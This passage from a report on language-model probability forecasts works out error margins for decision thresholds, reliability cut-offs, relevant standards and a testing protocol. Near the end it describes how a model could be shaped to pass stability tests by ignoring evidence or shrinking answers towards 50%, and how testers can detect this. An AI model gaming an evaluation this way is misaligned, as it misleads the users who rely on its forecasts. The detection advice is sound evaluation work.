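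The penalty also exists only if the training data present evidence in different orders. If the strongest evidence always comes first, a model can improve its score by giving extra weight to the first item, but it will then make mistakes on shuffled lists. The training data must vary in wording for the same reason. Training for accuracy did not prevent order effects on EDB-Bio, where the most accurate classifier also had the largest primacy effect.

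A trainer can show the model the same evidence in two orders and add a penalty proportional to (*q*₁ − *q*₂)². This increases the weight on disagreement, which is only a quarter in the formula above. The penalty can't replace the scoring rule, because a model that always answers 50% incurs no penalty. Too strong a penalty could also push the model towards ignoring useful evidence, so the trainer has to check accuracy on new questions as well as the difference between orders. If the order of some evidence carries information, that evidence should keep its dates or be left out of the shuffled pairs. Otherwise, the model will learn to ignore a real clue.

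## How much reliability to require before relying on a forecast

How steady a forecast needs to be depends on how it will be used. Suppose a company can insure itself against a strike at a supplier. A strike would cost $1 million and full cover costs $100,000, so the insurance is worth buying if the probability of a strike is above 10%. The company asks a language model for that probability. Over all acceptable orders, wordings and runs, the model's answers average 12%, with a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 4 percentage points.

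### Acting above a threshold

If the errors are normally distributed, about 31% of new readings will fall below 10%, which is only half a standard error of measurement (SEM) below the average. The company would decide not to insure if it relied on any one of those readings.

In practice the company doesn't know the average. If it has only one reading, 12%, both that reading and the next will contain error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points. The chance that the second reading falls below 10% is then about 36%, assuming the company had no earlier reason to expect a higher or lower average.

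Averaging several readings reduces the risk. To keep the chance of ending up on the wrong side of the threshold at 5% or less, the company needs at least this many:

number of readings = (1.645 × SEM / distance from the threshold)²

| Distance of the average from the threshold | Readings needed, SEM of 4 points |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 44 |
| 2 points | 11 |
| 4 points | 3 |
| 8 points | 1 |

These numbers hold only if the errors are independent, so each reading needs a new order and wording as well as a new run. An SEM of 4 points may also be too low, since Cao and colleagues' forecasting agent varied by about that much between runs alone. With the SEM of 8.4 points from the worked example on reliability, 41% of single readings would fall below 10%, and the company would need 48 readings instead of 11.

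The normal distribution describes readings poorly near 0% and 100%. With an average of 2% and an SEM of 4 points, for example, it implies that 31% of readings are negative. Near these limits, it is safer to collect readings and count how many cross the threshold.

### Tracking a change

Suppose the company asks again a month later and gets 20% instead of 12%. Each reading has an SEM of 4 points, so the two must differ by 1.96 × √2 × 4, or about 11 points, to exceed measurement error at the 95% level. The 8-point rise could easily be noise. Test users make similar calculations when they compare two scores, and Harvill (1991) covers such comparisons in *Standard Error of Measurement*, a teaching module on educational tests.

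The 11-point limit reduces false alarms, but the company would still miss a real 11-point rise in the model's average about half the time. The average would have to rise by about 16 points for the company to notice 80% of the time. With five readings each month, the limit falls to 5 points. A company that tracks 100 suppliers should still expect about five false alarms a month if nothing changes.

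When a company measures how a forecast changes from month to month, it helps to use the same set of prompts each time. If one wording always adds 5 points, that bias cancels when the company subtracts one month's reading from the other, though it would still distort a comparison with a threshold. The bias may not stay the same if new evidence changes how the older items affect the answer, or if the company switches to a new version of the model.

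### Ranking many questions

Someone picking the 20 most likely events out of 200 for a closer look can tolerate more error. In the worked example, the true scores of a varied set of questions had a standard deviation of 24.5 points. If the scores and errors are roughly normal, an SEM of 8.4 points puts about 11% of random pairs in the wrong order. Most of these mistakes involve near ties. Two questions 5 points apart are misordered 34% of the time, but two questions 30 points apart are misordered less than 1% of the time. For the similar questions in the same example, whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 7 points, the share of misordered pairs rises to 28%.

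### Where 0.7 and 0.9 come from

Many researchers judge a measurement by whether its reliability passes a customary cut-off, usually 0.7, and cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, went back to the book. Nunnally had written that a satisfactory reliability depends on how someone uses the measure, and gave different figures for different uses:

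| Use | Nunnally's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Early stages of research, to save time and energy | 0.70 |
| Basic research on correlations and differences between group averages | 0.80 |
| Important decisions that depend on one person's exact score | At least 0.90, preferably 0.95 |

The figure for early research had been 0.50 or 0.60 in the 1967 edition. Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in 11 journals, published from 2000 to 2004, that cited Nunnally for the 0.70 cut-off. Only four cited him in connection with early research or developing a new scale, while 26 reported basic or applied research, for which Nunnally recommended higher values. Lance and colleagues call the 0.70 cut-off "quite arbitrary" and conclude that deciding what reliability is adequate will always be a judgment call.

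The last row of the table best fits a company that acts on a single forecast, but even a reliability of 0.95 wouldn't guarantee the same decision if the model were asked again. The standard error of measurement (SEM) equals the standard deviation of the readings multiplied by √(1 − reliability), so at the same reliability, the error is larger when readings vary more from question to question. The next table shows how often a single reading falls on the wrong side of a threshold 2 points from the model's average.

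| Reliability | Varied questions (readings have an SD of 25 points) | Similar questions (SD of 8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 44% | 32% |
| 0.80 | 43% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 13% |

A reliability of 0.95 on the varied questions leads to more wrong decisions here than 0.70 on the similar ones.

A low coefficient can also be harmless. Suppose the company has 50 suppliers whose strike probabilities are all close to 30%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With an SEM of 4 points, the reliability is only 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, which is below every customary cut-off. Even for a supplier at 25%, a reading below 10% would be an error of almost four SEMs. The company would therefore practically always make the same decision, though it couldn't tell which supplier was most likely to have a strike.

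A fixed cut-off also turns tiny differences in reliability into large differences in the number of questions required. Anand calculated how many questions a single model, judging with MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, would need to reach a reliability of 0.8 on that benchmark. In the full data, reliability could rise to at most 0.804, and the model would need 860 questions. In a slightly smaller set, chosen to allow a fair comparison with other instructions, the maximum was 0.798, so no number of questions would be enough.

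### Criteria in recent studies of models

Some researchers have applied the old cut-offs to language models. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* requires a reliability above 0.7, citing Nunnally. It also requires a *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the average) below 0.1 across versions of the prompt. The paper supports this limit with conventions from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology, and applies it to a statistic calculated from the judge's ratings.

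The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) would work badly for probabilities, because it depends on whether the question asks for the probability that an event will happen or that it won't. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 1 point around an average of 2%, the coefficient is 0.5 and the model fails. When the question is reversed and the answers have the same standard deviation around 98%, the coefficient is 0.01 and the model passes.

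A more flexible approach is to decide how precise the average has to be and sample until it reaches that precision. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* gives the example of running a test until the 95% confidence interval for the average score is within ±0.2 on a five-point scale. It suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary. In this workflow, the requirement also depends on how the model will be used. A researcher who builds a text classifier for repeated use has to test its reliability, but one who uses a model once to write materials for an experiment doesn't.

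For a forecast whose readings have a standard deviation of 4 points, an interval of ±2 points takes about 16 readings and an interval of ±1 point takes about 62. The stopping rule also needs a minimum number of readings, because models tend to answer in round numbers. If the first three answers are all 10%, the calculated interval has zero width and sampling would stop too early. The readings must also cover different wordings. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many rewordings a researcher needs for a meaningful result.

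Anand recommends publishing the minimum detectable difference next to any claimed improvement. In 17 published comparisons on MT-Bench, the median improvement was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand found that two systems would have to differ by at least 0.54 points for the benchmark to detect the difference, and none of the 17 improvements was that large. Most papers that use a model as a judge also omit information readers need to check the results. Of those Anand audited, only about a fifth stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation, 46% reported any uncertainty, and 39% specified the version of the judge.

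### What existing standards require

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, leave the minimum reliability to professional judgment. They call for more precision when a decision is hard to reverse and accept less when other information can corroborate it. Several of their requirements would suit model forecasts. Stating only that a test has a reliability of 0.90 is unacceptable. Test publishers should also state which conditions they allowed to vary, and report the standard error of measurement (SEM) in the units of the score and near any cut-off. If a test is used to classify people, the publisher should estimate the percentage who would be classified the same way twice.

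These rules are for tests that people take. The associations are revising them, and *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for the new edition to address AI and machine learning.

The rules for intelligence analysts are more relevant because these analysts forecast events. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) divides the probability scale into seven named bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts must explain what makes them uncertain, how far a judgment depends on assumptions, and what new information would change it. They must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment, and may not put both in the same sentence.

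The bands would hide some of a model's noise. In the insurance example, 12% is in the "very unlikely" band, which runs from 5% to 20%, and about 94% of readings would stay there. But if the average were 20%, the readings would split evenly between two bands. The band names also don't help with the decision, because the company's 10% threshold is inside the "very unlikely" band.

An ODNI directive requires analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning changed a judgment. An analyst who relied on a model could do this properly only after checking that the change was larger than the model's noise. But the directive doesn't mention probabilities from models or require analysts to show that they would reach the same judgment twice.

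Guidance on testing AI covers repeated runs but not forecasts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the shared advice of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends several trials per question, a measure of uncertainty, and a record of the model version, provider and settings. The provider matters because two companies can run the same model in ways that materially change its abilities. The guidance is mostly about tests of capability, such as answering science questions. It doesn't set a number of trials, and it leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first.

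The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted voluntary practices for benchmark tests, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on them until March 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a later NIST draft gives organizations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That suits forecasts, because the reliability required depends on the decision. But none of these documents specifies how stable a model's stated probability of an event should be.

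### A protocol for testing and reporting

A user can put together a suitable test from the existing pieces:

1. Write down the decision first, including the threshold or the smallest change that matters, and how often a wrong reading would be acceptable.
2. Use one dated version of the model from one provider, and record the settings, tools and date. If the vendor offers only an undated name, repeat part of the test before each later use.
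3. Choose questions similar to the real ones, with enough of them near the threshold. Refine the prompt on separate questions. The International Network lists tuning and testing on the same data among the most common and consequential mistakes.
4. Ask each question several times in new conversations, changing the order of exchangeable evidence and using several equivalent wordings. Rerun some prompts unchanged to see how much of the variation is sampling noise, and check that the replies are new rather than stored copies.
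5. Calculate the SEM, especially near the threshold, and the share of pairs of readings for the same question that fall on opposite sides of the threshold.
6. Measure accuracy on questions whose outcomes are known to the tester but not available to the model.

If *k* out of *n* readings are above the threshold, the share of pairs of readings that fall on opposite sides of it is 2*k*(*n* − *k*)/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. If six out of eight are above it, the share is 43%. This calculation doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors.

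Here is what the company's results might look like, with invented numbers:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Decision | Insure if the probability is above 10% |
| Stability test | 60 questions, 8 readings of each |
| SEM for questions averaging 5% to 15% | 4 points |
| Pairs on opposite sides of 10%, same questions | 37% |
| Brier score on 300 resolved questions | 0.12, compared with 0.16 for always answering 20% |
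| Resolved forecasts between 5% and 15% | 80, of which 7 events happened (9%) |

The table shows that the model is useful overall, but that a single reading near 10% isn't enough for the company to act on. The last row is much less certain than the SEM. With 80 forecasts, the observed frequency of 9% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true frequency could be above or below 10%. Estimating a frequency near 10% to within ±2 points takes about 860 resolved forecasts, whereas 16 readings are enough to estimate the model's own average that precisely. Because stability is so much quicker to measure, users may treat it as a substitute for accuracy, even though a steady forecast can be wrong.

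For each real forecast, the company should record the average, the number of readings, the SEM, the model version and the date. With 11 readings, the average is 12% and the SEM is 1.2 points, so the model's long-run average probably lies between roughly 10% and 14%. The true chance of a strike could be far outside that range.

### Objections to strict testing

Human advisers are noisy too, and few people test them before taking their advice. The physicians who read the same file in two orders ended up 8 points apart on average. In a matched comparison, Anand found that model judges scored answers more consistently than human experts, and far more consistently than crowd workers. Rejecting a model with an SEM of 4 points in favor of a person with an SEM of 8 would make little sense. The relevant comparison is between the model and the adviser the user would otherwise have, on the same questions.

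The model's noise is still harmful, because a company that acts on a single forecast near its threshold will often make the wrong choice, whether a person or a model provides it. But a model's noise is much easier to reduce, because a model can give a forecast 11 times, starting each time from an empty conversation, whereas a person would remember the earlier answers. It is therefore reasonable to expect more steadiness from a model.

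Few benchmark studies measure uncertainty, partly because repeating experiments takes time and money, according to *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024). For a single decision, the user can calculate whether more readings are worth buying. If the correct probability of a strike is 12%, going without insurance has an expected cost of $120,000, which is $20,000 more than the premium. A user who relies on one reading makes that mistake 31% of the time, for an average loss of about $6,200. Averaging 11 readings reduces the error rate to 4.9% and the average loss to about $1,000. The ten extra readings therefore save about $5,200, far more than most model calls cost. If the possible loss were $10 and the premium $1, they would save about 5 cents.

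Many forecasts need only one reading. With an SEM of 4 points, the company can stop after the first reading if that reading is at least 7 points from the threshold. The stability test takes 480 calls in the example, and the company can use its results for every similar forecast until the model changes.

A more serious worry is that developers could train models to pass the test. A model that ignores the evidence would pass easily, and it would also incur no training penalty for disagreement between orders. A subtler method is to move every answer halfway towards 50%. This halves the SEM, so a user who looked only at the SEM would think the model had improved, but it also halves the differences between questions, so the reliability stays the same. The strike forecast would average 31% instead of 12%, and the company would insure against almost everything.

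A developer can make a model look more stable by shrinking its forecasts towards 50%. Reporting accuracy alongside stability makes this easier to detect, because shrinking good forecasts worsens their Brier score. Testers can also write wordings the developer hasn't seen, and include pairs of prompts in which the evidence itself differs. A useful model should change its answer when a tester reverses a strong piece of evidence, and stay nearly the same when the tester only moves that evidence within the prompt. Psychological testing involves the same trade-off. Lance and colleagues note that the 1994 edition of Nunnally's textbook advised readers never to switch to a less valid measure just because it was more reliable.
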